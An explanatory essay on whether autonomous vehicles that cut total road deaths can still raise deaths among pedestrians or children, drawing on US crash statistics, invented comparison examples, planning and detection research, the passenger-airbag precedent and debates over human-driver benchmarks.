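# Autonomous vehicles that are safer overall but less safe for some: weighing pedestrian, child and occupant deaths

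## How total road deaths can fall while one kind rises

The main argument for allowing autonomous vehicles (cars, vans and trucks driven by a computer) on public roads is that they could crash less often than human drivers and so reduce road deaths. Most people who die on the roads are riding in a vehicle, but many are walking, cycling or on motorcycles, and some are children. A technology can reduce total deaths without reducing deaths in every group. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2021) gave the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, saving 900 lives overall. Goodall thought this might still be unacceptable, because one class of road user should not be made safer by making another less safe.

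He spends most of his paper looking for the crash rate that automated vehicles ought to beat, and introduces the case near the end to warn against relying on any single figure. He does not argue for the verdict at length, and he leaves others to work out exactly when a rise in one group's crash risk is permissible. His vehicle is hypothetical. The crash record of Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, does not establish that its cars lower overall risk while raising it for one group.

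### What a driving system is, and where it works

Plenty of new cars steer and brake for themselves while a person sits behind the wheel, ready to step in. The vehicles at issue here need no such person. Their hardware and software, together the driving system, do all of the driving and also cope when something goes wrong. On the scale that the engineering body SAE International publishes, this is Level 4 automation. It changes what researchers have to measure. They can judge an airbag on frontal crashes, because it works only there. A driving system is responsible for the whole trip, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for comparing its crash rate across all of its driving with a human benchmark, meaning the rate of crashes, injuries or deaths when people drive. (All of them work for Waymo.)

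The comparison is difficult because driving systems do not go everywhere that people go. Each has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds and weather in which it can work. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that developers may require a vehicle to stay within some distance of a base, keep to highways, stop operating at night or in heavy rain, or take routes that avoid left turns and roundabouts.

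These limits affect the human benchmark. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driving system in San Francisco that was first tested in areas with a lower crash rate than the county average. After its commercial launch it moved into denser districts, where the benchmark was more than 30% above the county's. The limits also affect which people a driving system encounters and has to protect. According to *Pedestrians* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 84% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in urban areas and 76% happened in the dark. Combined with the urban and rural totals in NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), the urban percentage implies that pedestrians account for about one in four urban road deaths and about one in fourteen rural ones.

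### Who dies on American roads

The latest full count is for 2024. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 39,254 deaths, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled, revised from 39,345 and 1.20. For 2025, the agency estimates 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10. The table breaks down both years by type of road user.

| Category | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths in 2025 (estimate) | Change |
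|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants of cars and light trucks | 22,713 | 20,490 | −10% |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 6,529 | −8% |
| Motorcyclists | 6,228 | 5,758 | −8% |
| Cyclists | 1,103 | 1,148 | +4% |
| All road deaths | 39,254 | 36,640 | −7% |
| Children under 15, in any role | 1,037 | 918 | −12% |

The total also includes people in heavy trucks and buses and a few smaller groups. The children's row overlaps with the others, since a child who dies in a car is also a car occupant. (NHTSA's usual count of children for 2024 is 1,032; the 1,037 includes an allowance for victims of unknown age.) So far, 2026 has only a half-year total. NHTSA's November 10 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, compared with 1.05 in the first half of 2025, but does not break the total down by category.

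The cyclists' row shows deaths rising in one category while the total fell, but it is weak evidence because the rise is only 45 deaths and the 2025 figures are projections. NHTSA took the fatal crashes it had coded so far and scaled them up by month and region to match its estimate of the total. Older, final counts are stronger evidence. In 2018 all road deaths fell by 638 while pedestrian deaths rose by 299, from 6,075 to 6,374. In 2022 the total fell by 509 and pedestrian deaths rose by 123. Humans did most of the driving in those years, so the pattern can occur without driverless cars, and a rise in one category alongside a fall in the total does not prove that the same cause produced both.

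Child deaths are a small enough share of all road deaths that a large rise in them could go unnoticed in the national total. Of the 1,032 children killed in 2024, most (677) were riding in passenger vehicles and 172 were pedestrians, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026). Cyclists made up about 5% of child deaths, according to *Fatality Facts 2024 Children* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. If the number of children killed on foot had doubled, the national total would have risen by less than half of one percent, which is well within its normal change from year to year.

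### Number, rate and share

Claims about road safety often switch between three measures. The first is the number of deaths. The second is the death rate, which is the number of deaths per unit of travel, usually 100 million vehicle miles. The third is a category's share, which is its deaths as a fraction of all road deaths.

When people drive more or less than before, the number of road deaths and the death rate per mile can change by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, Americans drove 11% fewer miles but deaths rose by 7%, so the rate rose by 21%, from 1.11 to 1.34 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Between 2015 and 2025, deaths rose by 3% but the rate fell by 4%, because driving had grown by 7%. Both comparisons come from *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) by TRIP, a transport research group.

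Share causes more trouble, because a rising share sounds like rising danger. Take pedestrians in 2023 and 2024. They were 7,367 of 41,025 deaths in 2023, which is 17.96%, and 7,080 of 39,254 in 2024, which is 18.04%. Their share rose. But vehicles covered 3,247 billion miles in the earlier year and 3,294 billion in the later one, so pedestrian deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 0.227 to 0.215. The algebra is short. Let *d* be the deaths in a category, *D* all road deaths and *M* the miles driven. Then

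share = *d* / *D* = (*d* / *M*) ÷ (*D* / *M*)

and the share is simply the category's rate divided by the overall rate. It goes up whenever the overall rate falls faster than the category's own. In 2024 the overall rate fell by 5.6% and the pedestrian rate by 5.3%, and that was enough.

The change in that one year is too small to matter much, but the same ambiguity is important over longer periods. NHTSA reports that people outside vehicles, including motorcyclists, made up 20% of American road deaths in 1996 and 38% in 2024. Car occupants may have become safer, everyone else may have become less safe, or both, and we need the death counts and miles driven to tell which. For pedestrians, those figures indicate a real worsening over the last decade. Between 2015 and 2024, pedestrian deaths rose from 5,494 to 7,080, their share of road deaths from 15% to 18%, and their rate from about 0.18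 to about 0.21 per 100 million vehicle miles.

A death rate also depends on which miles the deaths are divided by. The pedestrian rate above uses the miles that vehicles drive, so it measures how much harm driving does to people on foot, not how dangerous it is to walk a mile. The usual rate for motorcyclists uses their own miles. Motorcycles account for 0.7% of vehicle travel and 16% of deaths, and TRIP puts their riders' death rate in 2024 at 28 per 100 million miles, against 0.78 for people in passenger cars. Pedestrians also have a much higher death rate than car occupants when the rate uses the miles they walk. Using data from 2008 to 2017, Goodall calculated 14.7 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles that people walked, and 0.28 occupant deaths per 100 million miles that people rode in cars.

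His figures for buses show a vehicle that is much safer than a car for the people inside it but, per mile driven, worse for the people outside. A bus occupant ran about a nineteenth of a car occupant's risk of death per mile travelled. But for every 100 million miles that buses drove, 1.6 people outside them died, including people in other vehicles, which is twice the figure for cars. The order reverses when deaths are counted by time, with 17.8 deaths outside the vehicle per 100 million hours for buses and 20.9 for cars. This is because buses, which spend much of their time in dense city streets, average 11.4 miles an hour and cars 27.8, so a bus covers fewer miles in each hour.

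Anyone reporting on a driving system can make the same choice, and some denominators are easy to exploit. A company can improve its rate per passenger mile by putting more riders in the back seat, or its rate per vehicle mile by keeping its fleet on empty freeways. It could also improve its rate per vehicle hour by letting its cars idle in parking lots, which Goodall admits is unlikely. He recommends using vehicle miles and vehicle hours together.

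### System X and System Y

This example uses invented figures because real ones are too complicated to illustrate an argument about principle. Suppose that human driving in some country kills 1,000 people over a certain number of miles, and that either of two hypothetical driving systems could take over all of that driving. System X would halve total deaths, but very unevenly across categories. System Y would cut deaths in every category by 35%.

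| Deaths over the same miles (invented) | Human driving | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 700 | 210 | 455 |
| *of whom children* | *50* | *15* | *32.5* |
| Adults outside cars | 260 | 230 | 169 |
| Children on foot | 40 | 60 | 26 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **500** | **650** |

The table lists expected averages rather than counts from an actual year, which is why System Y can have half a child's death. All three columns cover the same number of miles, so a change in deaths is also a change in the death rate. At the American rate for 2025, a thousand deaths would correspond to roughly 91 billion miles, or about ten days of driving in the United States. One important difference from American conditions is that children on foot make up 4% of the deaths under human driving in the table, compared with about 0.4% in the United States in 2024. The invented figure is larger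 so that the effect is visible.

Under System X, 490 fewer car occupants and 30 fewer adults outside cars die, but 20 more children die on foot. This is a risk transfer, in which one group's risk rises as another's falls. System Y has no risk transfer, but 150 more people die under it than under System X. Both systems would pass the positive risk balance test, which requires only that a driving system cause less total harm than human driving.

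As the algebra predicts, each group's share of deaths stays the same under System Y, at 70% for car occupants, 26% for adults outside cars and 4% for children on foot. Under System X, the share for adults outside cars rises from 26% to 46%, although fewer of them die. The share for children on foot triples, from 4% to 12%, while their risk rises by half. Reporting only the shares would make System X look much more dangerous for adult pedestrians and cyclists, who are slightly safer with it than with human drivers.

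Whether deaths rise in any category also depends on how the categories are drawn. If everyone outside cars is counted together, System X lowers their deaths from 300 to 290. If all children are counted together, it lowers theirs from 90 to 75, because 35 fewer die in cars and 20 more die on foot. (System Y would lower theirs to 58.5.) With either grouping, no category has more deaths under System X than under human driving. The rise appears only when children on foot are counted separately from both children in cars and adults on the street.

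## How a driving system can shift risk between occupants, pedestrians and children

The pattern in System X's column could arise without anyone programming the system to value car occupants above children. It could come from ordinary choices about lane position and braking, from sensors that detect some people later than others, or from changes in how many people ride in cars and how far the cars travel.

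### Planning: who gets the extra room

A driving system generates possible paths many times a second, scores them and follows the best one. Every path leaves a small chance of a collision, and giving one person more room often leaves less for someone else. Human drivers make the same trade-offs by habit. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that engineers have to build these trade-offs into software, which then applies them in every vehicle. One of their examples is a crosswalk with a poor view, where slowing down protects anyone about to step out, while holding speed keeps traffic moving.

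A common way to score a path is by expected harm, which is the severity of each possible bad event multiplied by its probability, added up over all the events. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, takes an example from a Google patent. A driverless car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see whether the light is red or the truck has broken down, but moving carries some risk. The patent puts illustrative numbers on the possible crashes:

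| Possible crash | Severity | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.5** |

Losing the sensors' current view adds another 1.5, and if the car needs to turn right at the light, the disruption to its route adds 50. The software would change lanes only if seeing the light were worth more than the total.

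The total does not show how the harm is divided between people. Suppose a different way of making the move doubled the chance of hitting the pedestrian, to 0.002%, and cut the chance of a crash from behind to 0.02%. The pedestrian's line would rise by 1, the other would fall by 1, and the total would still be 6.5. Software that compared only totals would treat the two manoeuvres as equal, although the second is twice as likely to hit the pedestrian. Calculating a separate sum for each person would show the difference.

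The severity figures have to come from somewhere. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate them from physics and American crash data. When vehicle A collides with vehicle B, the change in A's speed is

Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × closing speed

where *m* is mass. If a two-tonne car and a one-tonne car meet at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the heavy car's speed changes by 20 km/h and the light car's by 40. A statistical curve then converts the change in speed, together with the area of impact, into a probability of serious injury. The researchers fitted one curve for people in vehicles and another for people outside them. They deliberately left out age, so their planner treats a child on foot like any other pedestrian.

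The planner also has to combine the risks of different people. Its scoring formula includes the average risk across road users, the average difference between their risks, a penalty for the worst possible injury, and a discount on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. The weights on these terms can change which path it chooses. In an invented example, a car can pass a cyclist on two paths. On the first, the car's occupant has a risk of 2 and the cyclist 6; on the second, the occupant has 5 and the cyclist 4. The first path has the lower average, 4 against 4.5, but the gap between occupant and cyclist is 4 on the first and 1 on the second. A planner that gave the average and the gap equal weight would score the paths 8 and 5.5 and choose the second, which lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the total.

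Geisslinger and his co-authors tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against one that minimised only the risk to the car itself and one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, theirs exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less danger than the one that minimised only the car's risk, with little added risk to the car. The simulated crashes supported this less clearly, since vulnerable road users suffered about the same total harm under both planners. There were few crashes, and the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car.

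A car may misjudge other people's risk if it considers only its own point of view. When overtaking, for example, it may have a clear view of a slower vehicle whose driver cannot see it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates each risk twice, once from the car's side and once from the other road user's, in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, merges and on a highway. In one left turn across traffic, the car turned ahead of an approaching vehicle when its planner counted only the car's own risk, but waited when the planner counted everyone's. Across all the scenarios, counting everyone's risk raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Counting only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because it shifted so much risk onto the car.

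These percentages are changes in a modelled risk score, and the traffic did not respond to the car, so they can't be used to estimate how many people would be hurt on a real street. They do show that changing one part of the scoring formula can considerably change how the same vehicle, with the same sensors, distributes risk.

Lane position is perhaps the clearest example. Another Google patent that Goodall discusses describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car would move away from the truck to minimise total harm, since hitting the small car would probably do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone's consent. Following distance can shift risk in the same way. If the software leaves a longer gap behind vehicles that do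 unusually severe damage in a crash, a larger share of its remaining crashes will be with small, cheap cars. Both patents describe possibilities and are not evidence of how any company's cars drive today.

### Braking or swerving

Each person's share of the risk is larger and easier to see when a crash is imminent. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Berkey describes a car that has swerved to avoid an animal and stopped across both lanes of a country road, with a driver and a passenger inside. A driverless SUV carrying one person is too close to stop in time, and a truck is approaching in the other lane. Berkey assigns probabilities to three responses, and the last column shows the expected deaths they imply.

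| What the SUV does | Risk to its own occupant | Expected deaths, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane and hits the car | 10% chance of a moderately serious injury | about 1 |
| Swerves into a concrete wall | 30% chance of a serious injury, 2% of death | 0.02 |
| Swerves across the other lane to the far shoulder | 10% chance of a minor injury | about 1.26 |

The last figure is the product of a 70% chance that the truck driver swerves in response and hits the stopped car, a 90% chance that such a crash kills both people in it, and the two lives lost if it does. The option safest for the SUV's occupant is the deadliest overall. Berkey worries that software that always protected its own passengers would regularly shift risk onto people in ordinary cars, who would probably be poorer.

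Some philosophers doubt that cars will have to choose whom to hit. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024), a review of the debate, reports Davnall's argument that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash because of how vehicles handle. It also reports Himmelreich's point that a car with enough control to swerve deliberately is probably not in an unavoidable crash. These are good reasons not to design a driving system around dramatic dilemmas, but they don't apply to lane position, speed and following distance, which the software sets long before anyone needs to brake.

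### The bull bar argument

In their 2019 paper *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan recast the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person rather than five, in terms of everyday driving instead of single crashes. A driving system repeats the same behaviour over enormous distances. Suppose that it keeps a little further from trucks and a little closer to cyclists. On any one trip the difference is negligible, and nobody can name a person whom it will kill. Over billions of miles it leads to fewer deaths among occupants and more among cyclists, in numbers that an analyst could estimate beforehand. Whoever sets the passing distance is therefore choosing between occupant deaths and cyclist deaths, without knowing who the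 victims will be. Rahwan made the same point in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, where he said that lane position and aggressive overtaking change the risks for cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

Bull bars are rigid metal frames on the front of a vehicle. They protect it when it hits an animal or another vehicle, but they make the impact worse for a pedestrian or cyclist. Drivers who fit them aren't choosing to kill anyone, but across a whole country bull bars change who dies. The European Union restricted them in the 2000s on evidence of this effect, without having to solve the trolley problem. Bonnefon and his co-authors argue that regulators could similarly assess a system's driving behavior by the pattern of casualties it produces.

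The comparison with bull bars works well for lane position, where a metre given to one person comes from another, but less well for speed. A rigid bar protects a car's occupants while endangering people outside it. Slowing down beside a line of parked cars makes a crash less severe for everyone in front of the car and usually for its passengers too. The main drawback is lost time, so a driving system's designers can often reduce a risk transfer by accepting slower trips, which a manufacturer of bull bars cannot do. The argument is also misleading if it treats all crashes as equally serious. The lane position that minimises collisions may not minimise deaths, because some collisions are much worse than others.

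### Perception: seeing some people later

A planner can give room only to people whom the system has detected. The system must find a person in the sensor data, track them and predict where they will go. Delay at any of these stages leaves less distance for braking. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 13 metres to stop. If it starts braking when a child is 13 metres ahead, it stops just short. A half-second delay uses up nearly 7 of those metres, and the car hits the child at about 22 mph.

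Children could be harder to detect because they are small, so they fill fewer pixels in a camera image and reflect fewer laser pulses. A parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide a whole child. Detection software also tends to do worse on whatever is rare in its training examples, and most pedestrians in street footage are adults. *A systematic review of safety-critical scenarios* (Deshmukh, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 47 dangerous encounters between automated vehicles and vulnerable road users from 39 studies. Thirteen involved the surroundings, and in ten of those something blocked the view, such as the corner of a building, other traffic or a pile of snow. The review includes children crossing the road, partly because children are poor at scanning for traffic, but it does not compare the detection of children and adults.

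Martim Brandão (2019), in *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms*, labelled the people in a standard set of photographs as children or adults and ran 24 leading detectors on them. All 24 missed children more often than adults. Xinyue Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on more than 8,000 street images and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Both studies used research detectors that are now several generations old, so they mainly show that such a gap can exist.

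Even if a current detector missed children more often than adults, the danger to children would remain uncertain. These tests used single photographs, while a driverless taxi has many chances to detect a person as it approaches, and may have laser and radar sensors as well as cameras. Missing a child at 80 metres matters little if the system detects the child at 60. The planner can also compensate by slowing down wherever a child might be hidden, before the system detects anyone. Detector tests also don't compare the system with human drivers, who overlook children too. A system could detect children less reliably than adults and still detect both better than human drivers do. Its weakness would then reduce the benefit to children without raising their risk.

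Tests of whole vehicles provide more direct evidence, though the best-known ones concern braking aids in cars that people drive. In 2019 the American Automobile Association drove four cars at 20 mph towards dummies. The cars avoided an adult dummy crossing in front of them 40% of the time, but hit a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars 89% of the time. Because the child dummy was both smaller and hidden until late, the test doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Clothing can also affect detection. In a test that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in January 2025, two of the three cars often failed to slow for an adult dummy wearing reflective strips like those worn by roadworkers, although the strips would have made a person easier for a human driver to see.

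A driving system that recognises children reliably can protect them more than others. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, suggested that manufacturers could program cars to slow down and leave more space around young children, whose movements are less predictable, provided that the cars can detect them accurately and that total harm to other groups does not rise above its current level. Children whom the system fails to recognise would not get this extra protection. Whether children have a stronger claim to it than others is a separate question.

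### Unexpected braking

Engineers could try to reduce how often a car fails to detect pedestrians by having it brake on weaker evidence, but it would then also brake needlessly more often. Deshmukh et al. describe studies in which guardrails and steel construction plates triggered false radar alarms, and others in which driver-assistance systems treated images projected for a split second as real objects.

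Developers therefore set a threshold below which the car keeps driving. HRI Podcast's *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) discusses the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car had such a threshold because stopping too often would have endangered others. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, Uber's software also delayed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. This delay used up most of the time left before impact.

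A lower threshold for braking puts much of the added risk on the people behind. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second driver needs a gap at least as long as their reaction time. A driver who follows one second behind and takes a second and a half to react will hit the car in front if it brakes to a stop. The threshold therefore divides risk between pedestrians and the occupants of both cars. People inside cars usually survive low-speed collisions that could kill someone on foot, so a lower threshold might produce more crashes but fewer deaths. Motorcyclists are an exception because they have no vehicle body to protect them if they run into the back of a braking car.

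### Empty cars and added miles

A driving system could change who gets hurt even if it crashed as often as human drivers and in the same kinds of collision, because a driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has no one inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver.

Suppose that driverless taxis and ordinary cars both carry 1.5 people on average when occupied, but the taxis run empty for 40% of their miles. The taxis would then carry an average of only 0.9 occupants per vehicle mile, so occupant injuries per vehicle mile would be 40% lower even if the taxis drove no more safely. Pedestrians don't benefit, because an empty car hits them just as hard. They would face two-thirds more risk per passenger mile, because the taxi drives about 1.67 miles for every mile with a passenger. To cancel this out, the software would need to cut pedestrian injuries per vehicle mile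 by 40%. Driverless taxis compare better if they replace ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty.

More trips would have a similar effect. The table for Systems X and Y uses the same number of miles under each. If deaths rise in proportion to distance, 13% more driving would raise the number of adults System X kills outside cars from 230 to 260, as many as human drivers kill now, and the number of children it kills on foot from 60 to about 68. Under System Y, driving would have to grow by 54% before deaths in any category reached the number human drivers cause now. The extra trips might also replace walking, which would leave fewer pedestrians to hit, but the danger to each person who still walked might not fall.

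### The passenger airbag

Passenger airbags are an earlier example of a safety device that saved adults but killed children. In the 1990s manufacturers fitted airbags to the front passenger seat as well as the driver's, and US federal law soon required both in all new cars. The federal standard required an airbag to protect an average-sized man without a seat belt in a 30 mph crash, so it had to inflate very fast. An adult sitting well back would reach the airbag after it had inflated, but it could hit a small child thrown forward by braking, or a baby in a rear-facing seat against the dashboard, while it was still inflating.

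Elisa Braver and colleagues (1997), in *Reductions in Deaths in Frontal Crashes Among Right Front Passengers in Vehicles Equipped With Passenger Air Bags*, used national records of fatal crashes to measure the effect of passenger airbags. To isolate that effect, they compared cars that had two front airbags with cars that had one for the driver only. Deaths of front passengers in frontal crashes were 18% lower than expected, but the risk of dying in such a crash was 34% higher for children under ten. Because far more adults than children ride in front, the harm to children appeared only when deaths were counted separately by age. Braver and colleagues concluded that airbags were killing more children than they saved. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, inflating airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, most of them children.

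Regulators soon found ways to make airbags safer for children while still protecting adults. Safety officials told parents to put children under 13 in the back seat, and new cars carried stronger warning labels. In 1997 NHTSA changed its test so that manufacturers could install less forceful airbags, and from 1998 it allowed some owners to fit an on-off switch. A rule issued in 2000 required airbags that either stay off when a small child is in the seat or inflate gently enough not to cause serious injury. Manufacturers had to prove this with dummies representing a baby, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. In 2006, Charles Kahane of NHTSA found that the risk of death for children up to 12 in the front seat was 45% lower with the less forceful airbags than with the earlier design, with no significant loss of protection for adults.

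Driving software resembles the airbag in that designers tune it to a test, and a test built around the average person can hide a danger to a smaller one. A rise in one group's deaths may also be a fault of the design that engineers can remove while keeping most of the benefit. They may even do it faster with software, since a company can update a whole fleet remotely, whereas most of the early airbags stayed in their cars until the cars were scrapped. (A faulty update spreads just as quickly.)

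But parents could protect their children from airbags by moving them to the back seat, whereas a child on the pavement cannot move out of reach of every driverless car in the city. Individual airbag victims could also be identified, because an airbag leaves characteristic injuries and investigators can often tell that a child would have survived without it. A driving system changes which crashes happen at all, so when one of its cars kills a pedestrian, investigators can reconstruct the software's mistakes but cannot usually say whether a human driver on the same street would have killed that person, or someone else.

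## Parity with human drivers and superiority over them

When a company or a regulator calls a driving system as safe as a human driver, it is usually comparing two totals. When researchers count deaths by category, the claim can mean four things. In the table, *h* is the human death rate and *s* is the system's.

| Standard | What it requires | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall parity | Total *s* equals total *h* | Does better | Does better |
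| Overall superiority | Total *s* is below total *h* | Yes, 500 deaths against 1,000 | Yes, 650 against 1,000 |
| Category-by-category parity | *s* is no higher than *h* in any category | No, 60 children on foot against 40 | Yes |
| Superiority in every category | *s* is below *h* in every category | No | Yes, by 35% in each |

Superiority in every category guarantees overall superiority, but the reverse is false, as System X shows. A system can also achieve parity in every category while making only one group safer. If it cut occupant deaths to 210, as System X does, and left everyone else's risk unchanged, 510 people would die, only ten more than with System X, and no group would be worse off.

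A positive risk balance means that autonomous vehicles are safer overall than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that a credible target should cover injuries as well as deaths, and should take into account whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

### Parity depends on how deaths are weighted

Parity is a single number when there is one category of deaths, but with several categories, many different mixes of deaths can be at parity. In the running example, human drivers kill 700 people in cars and 300 people outside them. If every death counts the same, a system that kills 800 people in cars and 200 outside is at parity, and so is one that kills 600 in cars and 400 outside. On a graph with one group's deaths on each axis, the mixes at parity all lie on a straight line through the point for human drivers.

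Changing the weights tilts the line. If each death outside a car counts double, human driving scores 700 + 2 × 300 = 1,300. The system that kills 800 and 200 scores 1,200, so it is now better than human drivers, while the one that kills 600 and 400 scores 1,400 and is worse. For any number of categories, with a weight *w* for each, a system is at parity when

*w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + …

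Only the human mix satisfies this equation for every choice of weights. Anyone who says a system with a different mix is at parity has therefore chosen weights, even if they all equal one.

The equation also shows how much extra weight on child pedestrian deaths would cancel System X's advantage. If each of those deaths has a weight of *w* and every other death has a weight of one, human driving scores 960 + 40*w* and System X scores 440 + 60*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 26, and System X is safer overall at any smaller weight. Rejecting System X therefore requires either a very large weight for those deaths or an objection that does not rely on weighing deaths against each other. System Y is better than human drivers whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive.

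### Which human driver?

The usual human benchmark is the average driver. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, to measure its effect on the status quo. That is the right comparison for estimating how many lives a system saves, since the trips it replaces include those of tired and drunk drivers. But it is a low standard for the system's own driving. Goodall points out that a system that only matches the average is statistically somewhere between a drunk driver and a sober one.

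Goodall therefore estimated the crash rate of a "model" driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. He used a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Analysts had examined 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving, noting in each whether the driver was impaired, distracted or making errors. Model driving accounted for 12.3% of the crashes. To turn that into a relative risk, Goodall also needed the share of all driving that was model driving, *b*, which he worked out from the figures for distraction. Distracted drivers accounted for 68.3% of crashes and 51.93% of ordinary driving, and their crash risk was twice that of model drivers, so

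2 = (0.683 / 0.5193) ÷ (0.123 / *b*), which gives *b* = 0.187

Model driving made up 18.7% of driving and 12.3% of crashes, so the average crash rate was about 1.5 times the model rate (0.187 / 0.123). Dividing the average of 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles by 1.5 gives a model rate of 1,347, which is 33% lower.

These crashes include many minor bumps that nobody would report to the police, so the 33% may not apply to deaths. Almost all of the reduction comes from attention. Attentive drivers had 1,350 crashes per 100 million miles, while sober ones had 2,010, barely below the average. Alcohol matters much more in fatal crashes, and more for some groups of victims than others. NHTSA's *Children* (2026) attributes 221 of the 1,032 child deaths in 2024 to crashes with a drunk driver. Those crashes account for about 25% of child deaths inside vehicles but only 11% of those outside. Removing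 drunk drivers from the benchmark would therefore probably lower it more for children in cars than for children on foot.

A stricter benchmark can change which standards a system meets. If a model driver caused a third fewer deaths in every category, the human column for Systems X and Y would fall to about 467 car occupants, 173 adults outside cars and 27 children on foot. System X would still be superior overall, with 500 deaths against 667, but it would be worse than the benchmark for adults outside cars as well as for children on foot. System Y, with its 35% reduction, would still be slightly better in every category.

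Britain's legal standard of a "careful and competent" driver has a similar aim. All such benchmarks are hard to measure. Police reports record how many crashes involved drunk drivers, but Waymo notes that nobody has good local figures for how many miles people drive drunk, so researchers cannot calculate a separate crash rate for sober drivers in each city.

The comparison also depends on the age of the human-driven cars. Driverless taxis are new, whereas the average human driver has a 12-year-old car with outdated safety features, according to Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, led by the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These percentages imply that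 the newer human-driven cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general.

Benchmarks also vary by place and change over time. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found 5 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles on Phoenix freeways and 14 on Atlanta's. A system that matched Atlanta's rate would be nearly three times as dangerous as human drivers on Phoenix freeways. The American death rate fell from 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, so a system that matched human drivers in 2024 and did not change would have been about 8% worse than them a year later.

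### When better brakes hide worse driving

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, use the term "risk subsidy" for a safety gain from a vehicle's equipment that hides a loss from its automated driving. They imagine automated vehicles with a fatality rate 10% below that of human drivers. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which all the automated vehicles have and many older cars lack. A person driving the same vehicle would be safer than the computer.

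Suppose ordinary cars kill 100 people over some distance, and new cars with automatic braking would kill 75 with people driving and 90 with a computer driving. The computer would cause 10% fewer deaths than the ordinary fleet but 20% more than people would in the same cars. Koopman and Widen cite a real case of this kind, though it concerns a feature that a human driver must supervise. Early adopters crashed an estimated 11% more often with the feature on than off, yet their cars still appeared much safer than the American fleet as a whole.

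People on the road care about their total risk, so a pedestrian has little reason to mind whether a car's brakes or its software saved her. But the distinction matters when the public has other options. If a driverless taxi replaces a trip in an old car, it is fair to compare the taxi with the average fleet. If a city could get the same braking by other means, such as requiring it in every taxi, the driverless taxi should be compared with a human-driven car that has it.

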